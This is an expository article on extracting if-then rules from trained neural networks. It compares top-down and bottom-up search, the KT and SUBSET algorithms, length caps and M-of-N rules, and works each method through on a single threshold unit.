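# Top-down search and bottom-up construction in rule extraction from neural networks

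## Rules, generality and the two directions of search

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. Training produces hundreds or thousands of numbers in the networks that Craven (1996) considered in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, and far more in current ones. Inspecting these numbers seldom reveals which inputs matter or how they combine. Each number is easy to understand on its own, but there are too many to follow together, and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others.

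Doctors want to know how a diagnostic system reaches its answers before they rely on it, and readable rules can show them. A scientist may also use the rules to find an unnoticed relationship in the data, and an engineer may see from them that the inputs need a better encoding. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 132 extraction methods for neural networks and other opaque predictors. They described the general purpose of these methods as inspection, which lets a system's designer work out how it behaves. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) dated the first method to 1988 and found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, and a revival in recent years.

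Craven argues for extracting rules from a network, rather than learning them directly from the data, because on some problems networks predict new cases better than rule learners do. Extraction is meant to keep that advantage while producing something readable. An extracted rule is therefore judged by how closely it matches the network's behaviour, and a good one reproduces the network's systematic mistakes.

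### One unit and its three rules

A network consists of units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, then adds up the products and its own constant, the bias. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 ("active") if this total is positive and 0 otherwise. A function with a sudden step like this is called a threshold function. If the bias is negative, the weighted inputs must add up to more than the size of the bias to activate the unit, which is why Craven also calls the bias a "threshold".

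Craven's example unit has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4, and the bias is -9. The unit is therefore active when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 - 4·x5 - 9 > 0.

Each of the three conditions in the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then the unit is active" is a literal, meaning a condition on one feature. The rule is conjunctive because all three must hold. With x1 and x2 true and x5 false, the total so far is 6 + 4 - 9 = 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open, and they add between 0 and 4 because x3 contributes 0 or 4 and x4 contributes nothing. (Craven's thesis prints the upper limit as 6, a slip that does not affect the argument.) The total is therefore between 1 and 5 and the unit is active in every case. This makes the rule valid, that is, its conclusion holds for every input that meets its conditions.

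The rule needs all three of its literals. Without "not x5", the input x5 may be true and subtract 4, so the total can fall to -3. Without x2 the total can also fall to -3, and without x1 it can fall to -5. A valid rule that becomes invalid if any one literal is removed is maximally general, and logicians call its set of conditions a prime implicant.

The unit has exactly three such rules:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then active;
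- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then active;
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then active.

The lowest possible total under each rule is 1. Five true-or-false inputs allow 32 combinations, and the unit is active on eight of them. x1 has to be true, because the other inputs can contribute at most 8 against a bias of -9. In addition, either x5 is false and at least one of x2 and x3 is true, or x2, x3 and x5 are all true. Each rule covers four of the eight combinations, with some overlap, and together the rules cover all eight. The input x4 appears in none of the rules because its weight is 0.

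Many networks replace step functions with smooth ones, such as the logistic function, which maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Rules still make sense for these networks, because a network used for classification always comes with a procedure that turns its outputs into a decision, such as "predict yes if the output exceeds 0.5". A logistic unit's output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its total exceeds 0, so the three rules above would carry over unchanged. In a network with one output per class, the usual procedure is to choose the class with the largest output, and a rule then states conditions under which a particular class is chosen.

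Craven also points out that a finite set of rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, since the number of possible inputs is finite. But this holds even if each rule describes only one input. Rules are worth extracting for their generality, and hardly anyone would call such a lookup table an explanation.

### The ordering of rules

A rule becomes more general when it loses a literal and more specific when it gains one. This orders the possible sets of conditions from general to specific. With three features, the empty rule is at the top. It has no conditions, so it applies to every input. The next level has the six rules with a single literal: x1, not x1, x2, not x2, x3 and not x3. The level below that has the rules with two literals, such as "x1 and not x3", and the bottom level has the eight rules that fix all three features, each of which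 covers exactly one input.

A top-down search can reach most rules by several routes. It can reach "x1 and not x3" from "x1" or from "not x3", and if it follows both routes, it does the same work twice. The standard remedy is to fix an order among the literals and add them only in that order, which leaves exactly one route to each rule.

The ordering by generality predates rule extraction and comes from concept learning, the problem of finding a description that fits the positive examples of a concept and excludes the negative ones. De Raedt and Bruynooghe (1992), in *A unifying framework for concept-learning algorithms*, build on Mitchell's 1982 account of concept learning as a search through possible descriptions. They define description A as more specific than description B if B covers every example that A covers. They add a top element that covers everything and a bottom element that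 covers nothing. "General-to-specific" systems start at the top and specialise, while "specific-to-general" systems start at the bottom and generalise.

The ordering is useful because failure spreads upward through it and success spreads downward. If a description covers a negative example, so does every generalisation of it, and a learner can discard them all at once. The same holds for extracted rules. An input that meets the conditions of "x1 and x2" but leaves the example unit inactive (x1, x2 and x5 true, x3 false) also refutes "x1", "x2" and the empty rule. Adding literals to a valid rule gives another valid rule, but the new rule is subsumed, meaning that a more general rule with the same conclusion makes it redundant. The valid rules therefore fill the lower part of the ordering and the invalid ones the upper part, with the maximally general valid rules along the boundary between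 them.

### Approaching the edge from above and from below

Top-down search starts from the empty rule and adds literals until the conclusion is certain. In the example unit, each added literal narrows the range of possible totals. Under the empty rule, the total ranges from -13 to 5. Adding x1 narrows the range to -7 to 5, adding x2 narrows it to -3 to 5, and adding "not x5" narrows it to 1 to 5. The lowest possible total is now above 0, so the rule is valid.

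Bottom-up construction starts from a specific example, the seed, and removes literals as long as the conclusion stays certain. Suppose the seed has x1, x2, x3 and x4 true and x5 false, giving a total of 5. Removing x4 does not change the total. Removing x3 widens the range to 1 to 5, which still guarantees the conclusion, and the rule is now "x1 and x2 and not x5". Removing any other literal would let the total drop below 0, so the construction ends. For continuous features such as age or temperature, the method widens an interval instead of removing a literal, say from "exactly 40" to "between 35 and 45".

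Both searches ended at the same rule, but they can go wrong in different ways. A top-down search might begin by adding x4 and arrive at "x4 and x1 and x2 and not x5", which is valid but has one literal too many. Trying all shorter rules before any longer one prevents this, but requires testing many more candidates. Bottom-up construction leaves no unnecessary literals if it tries to remove each one, but its result depends on the order of the attempts. From the same seed, removing x2 instead of x3 leads to "x1 and x3 and not x5", and removing "not x5" leads to "x1 and x2 and x3". Each run gives only one rule, so finding all three takes further runs, and some seeds cannot lead to all three. For example, an input where x1 and x2 are true and everything else is false can only lead to "x1 and x2 and not x5".

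A bottom-up construction that stops early still leaves a valid rule, though one more specific than necessary, whereas a top-down search that stops early may have only invalid candidates on the path it was following. A complete top-down search, however, finds all the maximally general rules. Craven notes that most other searches, unlike extraction searches, end at the first goal they reach.

Moving the idea from concept learning to networks changed what a candidate rule is tested against. A concept learner uses a stored list of examples, whereas an extractor can query the network on any input. A rule is valid only if it holds for every input that meets its conditions, including inputs that no one has recorded. For a single threshold unit, a simple calculation of the worst-case total is enough to check this. Networks with hidden layers have no such shortcut, so the way a rule is tested can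 matter as much as the direction of search.

### "Bottom-up" in other hands

Authors do not use "top-down" and "bottom-up" consistently. The best-known example is Anchors, a method that explains single predictions with short rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe it under the heading "Bottom-up Construction of Anchors", yet the construction starts with an empty rule that applies to every instance and adds one condition in each round. In the ordering of rules by generality, this is a top-down search. The name makes sense if it refers to building a rule up from nothing. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes the method, also uses "bottom-up" and describes the empty starting rule in the next sentence.

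Part of the confusion comes from the role of the example. Anchors uses an example from the start, as a bottom-up method does, but only to limit which conditions it can add. Each condition must be true of the instance being explained. De Raedt and Bruynooghe describe the same arrangement in AQ, a much older concept learner developed by Michalski. AQ picks a positive example that its rules do not yet cover and passes it to a subroutine called Induce, which starts at the top element and adds conditions taken from the example until no negative example fits the rule. AQ then adds the finished rule to its collection and picks another example.

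AQ is also hard to classify because its direction depends on whether one is ordering single rules or the whole collection. Each rule grows more specific while Induce works on it, but the collection grows more general, since every added rule covers more examples. Stecher, in *Separating Rule Refinement and Rule Selection Heuristics in Inductive Rule Learning*, makes the same distinction for rule learners in general, with rule selection running bottom-up and rule refinement typically running top-down. For a method that works on one rule at a time, the safest guide is where the rule starts. If it starts with no conditions, the search is top-down, regardless of the heading the method appears under.

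### Unit by unit, or the whole network at once

The example unit is connected directly to its inputs, but most networks have hidden units in between. Extraction methods for these networks also differ in a way that is independent of the direction of search.

A decompositional method extracts rules for individual units or layers and then combines them. In Craven's illustration, the output y is active if any of three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, is active. The rules for the hidden units are "if x1 and x2, then h1", "if x2 and x3 and x4, then h2" and "if x5, then h3". Substituting these conditions for the hidden units gives three rules for y in terms of the inputs alone.

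A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It presents inputs, observes outputs and relates the two directly. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list "eclectic" methods, which examine the internal units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

Extracting rules unit by unit usually takes less computation, according to Craven, but the saving depends on assuming that every hidden unit is either on or off. Hidden units in trained networks often output intermediate values, so rules that are correct for each unit when it is treated as a switch can combine into a rule that is wrong about the network. The rules can also be hard to read, because a hidden unit need not correspond to anything people have a name for, and larger networks tend to yield larger rule sets even when the function they compute is no more complicated.

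Craven calls the unit-by-unit methods "local" and the methods that relate inputs directly to outputs "global". This now causes misunderstanding because in current usage a local method explains the decision on one input and a global method explains the behaviour of the whole model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the current definitions. Ribeiro and colleagues also call Anchors local because an anchor explains one prediction, but it would be "global" in Craven's sense because it treats the model as a black box.

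The older and newer terms also don't match one to one. El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate Craven's "global" with "pedagogical" and his "local" with "decompositional and eclectic". But Craven's global group includes a method by Gallant that passes ranges of activation through the hidden layers, which no black-box method could do. By El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definitions, Gallant's method looks eclectic.

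### Four measures

A rule is either valid or not, and validity is the first thing to check. Some methods accept a weaker standard. Ribeiro and colleagues use precision, the share of inputs meeting the rule's conditions for which the model gives the rule's stated answer. Their examples require a precision of at least 95%, which sampling establishes only with high probability.

Coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of inputs to which at least one extracted rule applies. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules agree with the network, as opposed to accuracy, which compares the rules with the true answers. The number of rules is a rough stand-in for readability and is often reported with the number of conditions per rule.

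The example unit has only 32 possible inputs, so all four can be computed over the full set. In the table, the prediction is "inactive" wherever no rule applies.

| Extracted rules | All valid? | Coverage | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully specified rule for each active input | yes | 25% | 100% | 8 |
| The three maximally general rules | yes | 25% | 100% | 3 |
| Only "x1 and x2 and not x5" | yes | 12.5% | 87.5% | 1 |
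| Only "x1 and x2" | no | 25% | 87.5% | 1 |
| "x1 and at least 2 of: x2, x3, not x5" | yes | 25% | 100% | 1 |

The rules "x1 and x2 and not x5" and "x1 and x2" both have a fidelity of 87.5%, because each disagrees with the unit on four of the 32 inputs. The first is never wrong where it applies, but it misses four of the eight active inputs. The second misses only two and wrongly classifies two inactive inputs as active. Anyone who needs a guarantee therefore has to check validity separately. If a results table lists the rules only as "valid", readers should also ask how much of the input space they cover.

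Nobody can enumerate all the inputs to a realistic network, so researchers estimate coverage and fidelity from a sample, and the result depends on which sample they choose. El Mekkaoui and colleagues measure coverage over a set of input examples, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues measure it over artificial variations of the instance being explained, so two papers can report different coverage for the same rule.

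The last row of the table combines the fixed condition x1 with an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed literals hold. This replaces the three conjunctive rules with a single equivalent one. The gain is modest for five inputs but matters more for large networks, where, according to evidence Craven collected, purely conjunctive descriptions are often too long for anyone to understand.

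## KT and SUBSET: searching each unit's incoming weights

An extractor that works unit by unit needs only the network's weights. For each hidden or output unit, it searches the incoming connections for combinations of inputs that guarantee the unit will be active whatever the other inputs do. Fu (1991) introduced a search of this kind, KT, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*. Towell and Shavlik (1993) described a similar one, SUBSET, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Both build rules up from the weights that matter to a unit, and both are difficult to scale because the number of possible combinations doubles with every additional input.

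### Fu's KT algorithm

Fu reasoned that if training gives a network an inference structure that performs well and robustly, it makes sense to extract rules from that structure. KT works on networks with or without hidden layers. It produces confirming rules, which give conditions under which a unit is active, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which it is inactive. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* begins a survey of decompositional methods with KT.

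An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards being active, and one with a negative weight can only hold it back. The search for confirming rules therefore only needs to consider positively weighted inputs being true and negatively weighted inputs being false. Each input contributes one literal instead of two, which makes the search considerably smaller, as Towell and Shavlik note, citing Fu.

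KT then looks for conjunctive rules among these literals. According to Craven, it tries combinations only up to a maximum length. Duch notes in the undated tutorial *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that the sizes of the weights also help to limit the search. Without these two restrictions, KT would be a plain breadth-first search, which tests all the rules of one length before moving on to the next.

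Fu demonstrated KT on the detection of wind shear with infrared sensors and reported success. Wind shear is a sharp change in wind speed or direction over a short distance, and it endangers aircraft close to the ground. The demonstration is evidence that KT can work on a practical problem, but it doesn't establish how the work grows as units gain inputs.

### The search on the example unit

The example unit has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4 on the inputs x1 to x5, and a bias of -9. To test a candidate rule, the search sets every input that the rule does not specify to its least favourable value, which is false if the weight is positive and true if it is negative. If the weighted sum plus the bias is still above 0, the rule is valid.

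With no conditions, the worst case has x1, x2 and x3 false and x5 true, for a total of -9 - 4 = -13. Each literal raises this worst-case total by a fixed amount. Requiring x1 adds 6, and requiring x2 adds 4, as does requiring x3. Requiring "not x5" also adds 4, because it removes the -4 from the total. A literal on x4 adds nothing, so the search can leave x4 out. A rule is valid if its literals add a total of more than 13.

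| Literals in the rule | Candidates tested | Highest worst-case total | Valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -13 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | -7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | -3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best pairs add 10, which is not enough. Of the four triples, the three that include x1 add 14 and are valid. The fourth, "x2 and x3 and not x5", adds only 12 and leaves a worst case of -1. The search can skip the combination of all four literals because a valid triple already subsumes it. After 15 tests, the search has found all three maximally general rules and ruled out any others.

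Twelve of the 15 tests failed. If the search had kept x4, it would have had five literals instead of four and made 27 tests to return the same three rules. Few weights in a real network are exactly 0, so the search usually can't so easily discard an input that hardly matters.

Disconfirming rules come from the same calculation turned round. The search now sets the open inputs to their most favourable values and asks whether the total still fails to rise above 0. With nothing fixed, the best case is -9 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 5. The condition "not x1" takes away 6, which brings the total to -1 and is enough by itself. The conditions "not x2", "not x3" and "x5" take away 4 each, so any two of them suffice. The unit therefore has four disconfirming rules:

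- if not x1, then inactive;
- if not x2 and not x3, then inactive;
- if not x2 and x5, then inactive;
- if not x3 and x5, then inactive.

This search takes only eight tests. The four rules cover the 24 inputs on which the unit is inactive, and the three confirming rules cover the other eight, so every input falls under some rule. A reader who has only the confirming rules must assume that the unit is inactive wherever none of them applies. That assumption is safe only if the list of confirming rules is complete, which it may not be if the extractor stopped early.

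### SUBSET: positive weights first, then the exceptions

Towell and Shavlik wrote SUBSET as a "straw man", a standard of comparison for their own method for extracting M-of-N rules. By their account, though, subset algorithms were the state of the art in the published literature.

Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, starts from rules that people have written about a subject, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, and translates them into units and weights. It gives heavy weights to the connections that represent the rules and adds other connections with low weights, so that training can pick up what the rules missed. Training on examples then corrects the network, and extraction is meant to recover the corrected rules. They tested this on two problems from molecular biology.

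In its simplest form, a subset algorithm first looks for single connections that are enough to activate the unit and writes a rule for each. It then does the same for pairs, triples and larger sets until it has tried them all, and finally deletes the subsumed rules. Towell and Shavlik illustrate this with a unit A whose inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights, while input E has a negative weight of the same size. The algorithm finds five rules. Four each require three of the literals B, C, D and "not E", and the fifth requires all four, so it is redundant.

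SUBSET first searches the positively weighted connections for subsets whose weights add up to more than the size of the bias. Such a subset would activate the unit if no negatively weighted input were on. For each positive subset, SUBSET then calculates the surplus over the bias and searches the negative connections for minimal subsets whose combined weight is larger in size than that surplus. Each of these can cancel the positive subset. Under the final rule, the unit is active if everything in the positive subset is true and none of the negative subsets is entirely true.

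On the example unit, the first search looks for subsets whose total weight exceeds 9. It finds {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which each total 10, and {x1, x2, x3}, which totals 14. The first two exceed 9 by only 1, and x5 can subtract 4, so their rules must include "not x5". The third exceeds 9 by 5, which x5 cannot cancel, so its rule needs no exception. These are the same three rules as before.

SUBSET must keep {x1, x2, x3} even though it contains the smaller subset {x1, x2}. Discarding it would lose the rule "if x1 and x2 and x3, then active", which is the only one that applies when x5 is true. A larger positive subset has a larger surplus, so more opposing weight is needed to cancel it. Towell and Shavlik's specification therefore requires minimal subsets only on the negative side.

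Exceptions become more complicated when a unit has several negative inputs. Suppose the example unit had a sixth input, x6, also with a weight of -4. Then x5 and x6 could cancel {x1, x2, x3} together, but neither could alone. SUBSET handles this with an auxiliary condition, Z, which it uses nowhere else. It writes two rules, "if x5 and x6, then Z" and "if x1 and x2 and x3 and not Z, then active". Without Z, the second rule would have to be split into two ordinary conjunctive rules, one with "not x5" and one with "not x6". If there were ten exceptions of two inputs each, with no input in common, the ordinary form would need 2^10 = 1,024 rules, whereas SUBSET writes eleven. However, the reader must look up every exception before deciding whether SUBSET's main rule applies.

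### What the two caps leave out

Towell and Shavlik stop SUBSET from running to completion by limiting the number of positive subsets for each unit and the number of negative subsets for each positive one. If the limits are p and n, a unit yields up to p × (1 + n) rules, since each positive subset has one main rule and up to n rules for its exceptions. Within these limits, SUBSET searches by branch and bound, which skips groups of candidates that provably cannot succeed. Towell and Shavlik limit the number of rules rather than their length because their molecular-biology rules suggested that some would need many conditions.

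The two caps cause opposite kinds of error. If SUBSET reaches the limit on positive subsets, it misses some of the ways the unit can become active. With a limit of two on the example unit, it might return only "x1 and x2 and not x5" and "x1 and x3 and not x5". Both rules are valid, but they do not cover the two inputs that activate the unit when x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true. Coverage falls from 25% to 18.75%, and fidelity from 100% to 93.75%.

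The limit on negative subsets is more harmful because it can make rules invalid. In the version with six inputs, either x5 or x6 can cancel {x1, x2}. If the limit is one, SUBSET may record x5 as an exception but miss x6. It then returns "x1 and x2 and not x5", which is invalid. When x1, x2 and x6 are true and the other inputs are false, the total is 10 - 4 - 9 = -3, so the unit is inactive even though the rule's conditions are met.

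Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that extracted rules can err in both directions. They trace most of these errors to the cumulative effect of low-weight connections that appear in no rule, and they see no way to limit the kinds of error short of copying the unit exactly. For example, suppose a positive subset has a surplus of 1 and there are twenty negative inputs with a weight of -0.3 each. Any three of these subtract only 0.9, but any four subtract 1.2 and cancel the subset. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs from twenty, and an exact description in SUBSET's format needs a separate exception for each. No practical limit is that high, so SUBSET omits nearly all the exceptions, and the rule is wrong whenever four or more of these inputs are on and no listed exception covers them.

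With the limits they chose, Towell and Shavlik obtained about 300 rules in each of their two domains. They point out that many handwritten expert systems were larger, so a rule set of this size is at least potentially manageable. They also say that reproducing the network more accurately would generally take many more rules. The figure of 300 therefore reflects their compromise between size and accuracy, not the complexity of the networks.

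### From unit rules to network rules

Once every unit has its rules, the usual next step is to substitute the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules, which can multiply the number of rules. If the output rule is "if h1 and h2, then y", and h1 has three rules and h2 has two, substitution gives up to six rules for y. Some may be contradictory, for example requiring x4 to be both true and false, and others may be redundant. An output rule that mentions five hidden units with ten rules each could expand into 100,000 rules.

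Towell and Shavlik can avoid much of this expansion by keeping the hidden units in the rules under their original names. A hidden unit in their networks often begins as a concept from the starting rules, so "if B and C, then A" may be readable without substitution.

A hidden unit h1 with a negative weight into the output appears in the output's rules as "not h1". Disconfirming rules give the conditions under which h1 is inactive. If h1 is the example unit, the extractor can replace "not h1" with "not x1", with "not x2 and not x3", or with either of the other two disconfirming rules, and the guarantee still holds.

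An extractor without disconfirming rules might instead treat h1 as inactive whenever none of its confirming rules applies. A missing rule can then lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a cap has removed "if x1 and x2 and x3, then h1", and the output has the rule "if not h1, then y". When x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true, h1 is active, but no remaining rule for it applies. The extractor wrongly infers that h1 is inactive and therefore that y is active, which may also be false, even though every extracted rule about h1 is valid.

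Substitution can also produce rules that are less general than they could be. For example, a unit y might be active when h1 or h2 is active, where h1 is active when x1 and x2 are both true, and h2 is active when x1 is false and x2 is true. The rules for each unit are maximally general. Combining them gives "if x1 and x2, then y" and "if not x1 and x2, then y", but the network has a simpler valid rule, "if x2, then y". This rule can't be found by examining each unit's weights separately, so an extractor has to search again for such simplifications after combining the rules.

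### The cost of the search and the size of the answer

A conjunctive rule over n true-or-false features can omit each feature, include it, or include its negation, so there are 3^n possible rules, as Craven notes. When the sign of a weight determines whether the feature or its negation is useful, each feature is either omitted or included in its useful form, which reduces the number to 2^n.

For the five inputs of the example unit, the signs of the weights reduce the number of possible rules from 243 to 32. For 20 inputs, they reduce it from about 3.5 billion to about one million. The reduced number still doubles with each added input, and at 40 inputs it is above one trillion.

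Searching unit by unit also keeps n small, at least for the output layer, when a network has many inputs but few hidden units. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has at most 5 × 2^10 + 2^5 = 5,152 candidates across all its units. A search over rules that relate the ten inputs directly to the output has 3^10 = 59,049 candidates, because an input may help through one hidden unit and hinder through another, so the extractor can no longer fix its sign in advance.

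These are upper limits, and the actual number of tests depends on how soon valid rules turn up. Consider a unit with 21 inputs that all have a weight of 1. Changing its bias changes how many inputs must be on to activate it. The breadth-first search skips every candidate that contains a rule it has already found, which gives the following counts:

| The unit is active when | Candidates tested | Rules returned |
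|---|---|---|
| at least 1 input is on | 22 | 21 |
| at least 3 inputs are on | 1,562 | 1,330 |
| at least 11 inputs are on | 1,401,292 | 352,716 |
| all 21 inputs are on | 2,097,152 | 1 |

The unit that needs 11 inputs has a bias of -10. Any ten inputs give a total of 0, which is not enough, and any eleven give a total of 1. The search therefore has to reject all 1,048,576 combinations of up to ten literals. It then tests the 352,716 combinations of eleven, all of which are valid. It skips the other 695,860 candidates because they are longer and subsumed.

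A modern computer can easily compute 1.4 million sums, but someone reading one rule per second without a break would need about four days to finish the list that the search returns. A faster search would not shorten the list. When exactly eleven inputs are on, turning any one of them off makes the unit inactive, so a valid rule that covers this case must require all eleven. The unit therefore needs a separate rule for each of the 352,716 ways to choose eleven inputs. Any method that describes the unit completely with valid conjunctive rules must return at least this many, including a bottom-up method that generalises from examples.

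The unit that needs all 21 inputs poses the opposite problem. One rule describes it, but the breadth-first search tests all 2,097,152 combinations before it finds that rule. A better search helps here. Bottom-up construction could start from the input with everything on and try to remove each of the 21 conditions. Every removal would fail, so the description would be complete after 21 tests.

Some improvements to extraction therefore reduce the search effort, while others shorten the list of rules. Testing the heaviest weights first, for instance, makes the rules easier to find but does not shorten a complete list. Replacing conjunctive rules with the statement "at least 11 of these 21 inputs are on" shortens the list to a single line. Limiting the length of rules reduces both the effort and the list, but omits part of the description. With a limit of ten literals, the search would return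 no rules for the unit that needs eleven inputs.

### Units that are neither on nor off

Testing a candidate takes little computation because the worst case for a single unit is a sum. The search can also reuse earlier results, since adding a literal changes the worst-case total by the size of one weight. But for units that take input from a hidden layer, the sum is correct only if each hidden unit outputs either 0 or 1. This is the first of two assumptions that Towell and Shavlik state, and they describe it as common to most methods for extracting rules from trained networks.

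The example unit's three rules guarantee only a total of at least 1, which a logistic unit turns into an output of about 0.73. Suppose two hidden units both have a total of 1, and the output unit has a weight of 4 on each and a bias of -6. If hidden units could output only 0 or 1, both would output 1, the output unit's total would be 4 + 4 - 6 = 2, and the rule "if h1 and h2, then y" would be valid. The actual total is 4 × 0.73 + 4 × 0.73 - 6, or about -0.15. This puts the output just below 0.5, so the network doesn't predict y even though the rule does.

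Hidden units that the extractor treats as off also cause errors. A unit with a total input of -1 outputs about 0.27, so ten such units, each with a weight of 1, add 2.7 to a sum in which the extractor counts them as 0.

Towell and Shavlik do not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a slight change to the logistic function makes it resemble a step function. The function's slope parameter is normally 1. At a slope of 5, a total of 1 gives an output of about 0.993. In the example above, this change raises the output unit's total to about 1.95, which makes the rule correct.

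It is correct, however, because the network has changed. The original network predicts "no" for this input, whereas the steeper one predicts "yes". If a researcher steepens the function after training, the rules describe the altered network rather than the trained one, and the altered network's accuracy needs checking again. Training with a steep function from the start avoids this mismatch, and Craven lists Fu among those who did this.

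Craven also objects that special training, which makes extraction easier, may produce a network less suited to the problem. Each way of building and training a network has its own inductive bias, a tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. If the training is changed, the rules may be readable, but they do not explain the network that would have predicted best, which was the reason for extracting them.

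For networks trained in the ordinary way, Craven doubts the assumption about hidden units. He also doubts it for output units when there are more than two classes, because the network then usually predicts the class with the largest output. If the outputs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the network predicts the first class even though every output unit counts as inactive. If two outputs are 0.9 and 0.8, confirming rules may apply for both classes, and the rules don't determine which one the network will predict.

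These objections are strongest when the extracted rules are meant to be guaranteed valid. That guarantee requires a bound on the hidden units' actual outputs, which a sum that treats each unit as either on or off does not provide. If approximate rules are enough, users can measure how often the rules disagree with the network and may find the rate acceptable.

### Hidden units with a meaning of their own

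The second assumption is that training does not greatly alter the meaning of a unit. People need this to understand the rules, because a rule such as "if h3 and not h7, then y" explains something only if h3 and h7 stand for something. The assumption lets Towell and Shavlik label each extracted rule with the concept that the unit represented before training. They report that meanings were usually quite stable in the trained networks they examined, but they also cite work by Sutton (1986) suggesting that this may not hold in general.

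Craven objects that hidden units often lack a nameable meaning because of how networks store what they learn. Training can spread one useful feature across the activity of many units, with each unit contributing to several features. A rule for a single unit then describes parts of several features. Networks also often use a large set of hidden units to represent a smaller set of features, so describing the units one by one produces more rules than there are features. The problem is worst in very large networks, which sometimes predict best.

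The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different networks. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from named rules, and their evidence is that the names still applied after training. This supports SUBSET in the setting where they used it, but it gives little support to KT, which they class among the methods for general networks, whose hidden units have not been named in advance. Substituting inputs for hidden units removes the unnamed conditions from KT's rules, but it also multiplies the number of rules.

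## Smaller searches: depth limits, ordered weights and M-of-N rules

Researchers have reduced the top-down search by limiting rule length or by trying the largest weights first. Others have replaced conjunctive rules with M-of-N rules, which shorten both the search and the list of rules but describe a slightly altered network.

### Caps on the length of rules

Saito and Nakano (1988) built one of the first rule extractors, for a medical diagnosis system. As Craven describes it, their method searches breadth-first for conjunctive rules that relate the network's inputs directly to its outputs. One parameter caps the number of positive literals in a rule, such as "x1", and another caps the number of negative ones, such as "not x5". If a rule can have at most k literals in total, the number of candidates over n true-or-false features is

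C(n,0)·2^0 + C(n,1)·2^1 + ... + C(n,k)·2^k,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of n, and 2^i counts the ways to make each of them true or false.

With 20 features and a cap of four literals, this comes to 87,441 candidates, compared with about 3.5 billion without a cap. Doubling the number of features to 40 raises the count about 18-fold, to 1.5 million, while doubling the cap to eight instead raises it more than 500-fold, to 45 million. A capped search can therefore handle many inputs if short rules are enough to describe the network.

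Rules often need more conditions than a depth limit allows. With a cap of two, the search would find no rules for the example unit. Towell and Shavlik object that a cap that suits one problem may not suit another. In one of their molecular-biology tasks, the lowest safe cap could have required considering more than 100,000 sets of conditions. A low cap also doesn't ensure a readable result. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed only four conditions per rule but still extracted more than 400 rules for one output of a network with 23 outputs.

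Saito and Nakano also limited the search to combinations of literals that occur together in at least one training example. If no training example has both x1 and x2 true, the search skips "x1 and x2" and every rule that adds literals to it. For the example unit, this would leave only one of the three maximally general rules, "x1 and x3 and not x5". This is harmless if x1 and x2 can never occur together in practice. But if the combination is only rare, the rules leave out unfamiliar inputs, where a user may most want to know what the network will do.

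This second restriction saves little when the rules are short. Four features have only 16 combinations of values, and a hundred varied training examples will probably include them all. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred examples can include at most 100 of them. The restriction therefore mainly removes long candidates, which the cap has already removed.

### Accepting a rule after two queries

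For a single unit, KT can guarantee a rule by calculating the worst case. Saito and Nakano's test instead runs the whole network on two inputs. In the first, only the features in the rule's positive literals are true. In the second, the features that the rule requires to be false are also true. The method accepts the rule if the network predicts the class for the first input but not for the second.

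When the example unit has a sixth input, x6, the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" is invalid because x6 can also make the unit inactive. The rule still passes the test because the test keeps x6 off throughout. With only x1 and x2 true, the total is 1 and the unit is active. Switching on x5 lowers the total to -3 and makes the unit inactive.

Craven attributes such errors to the cap on negative literals. With a cap of one, the search cannot reach the valid rule "x1 and x2 and not x5 and not x6". Raising the cap would let the search reach this rule, but the shorter, invalid one would still pass the two queries.

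### Heaviest weights first

A search that works unit by unit can use the sizes of the weights as well as their signs. In the example unit, requiring x1 raises the worst-case total by 6, and no other literal raises it by more than 4. If x1 alone does not guarantee the conclusion, no other single literal can. Likewise, the two heaviest literals raise the total at least as much as any other pair, so testing them together can rule out every pair.

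| Literals in the rule | Candidates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty rule | the total can fall to -13, so the rule is invalid |
| 1 | "x1" | the total can fall to -7, so all single literals fail |
| 2 | "x1 and x2" | the total can fall to -3, so all pairs fail |
| 3 | all four triples | three are valid and one is not |

The search now takes seven tests instead of 15 and returns the same three rules. Unlike a cap, ordering does not reduce validity, generality or coverage. For the unit that is active only when all 21 of its equally weighted inputs are on, an ordered search needs one test for each rule length, or 22 tests instead of 2,097,152. But it must still write out all 352,716 rules for the unit that needs any 11 of the 21.

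Sethi and Yoo (1994) worked out a general limit for searches of this kind. By Craven's account, the number of candidates explored is at most of the order of

√(2n/π) · 2^n / n.

For 20 inputs, this expression gives about 187,000 out of about one million possible combinations. For 40 inputs, it gives about 139 billion out of 1.1 trillion. The share that remains falls slowly, from about 18% to 13%, while the number of remaining combinations still almost doubles with each added input.

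The expression is also a standard approximation to the number of ways to choose half of n inputs, which is the largest number of maximally general rules that a unit with n inputs can need. In the worst case, then, the exponential growth comes from the number of rules, not from the search.

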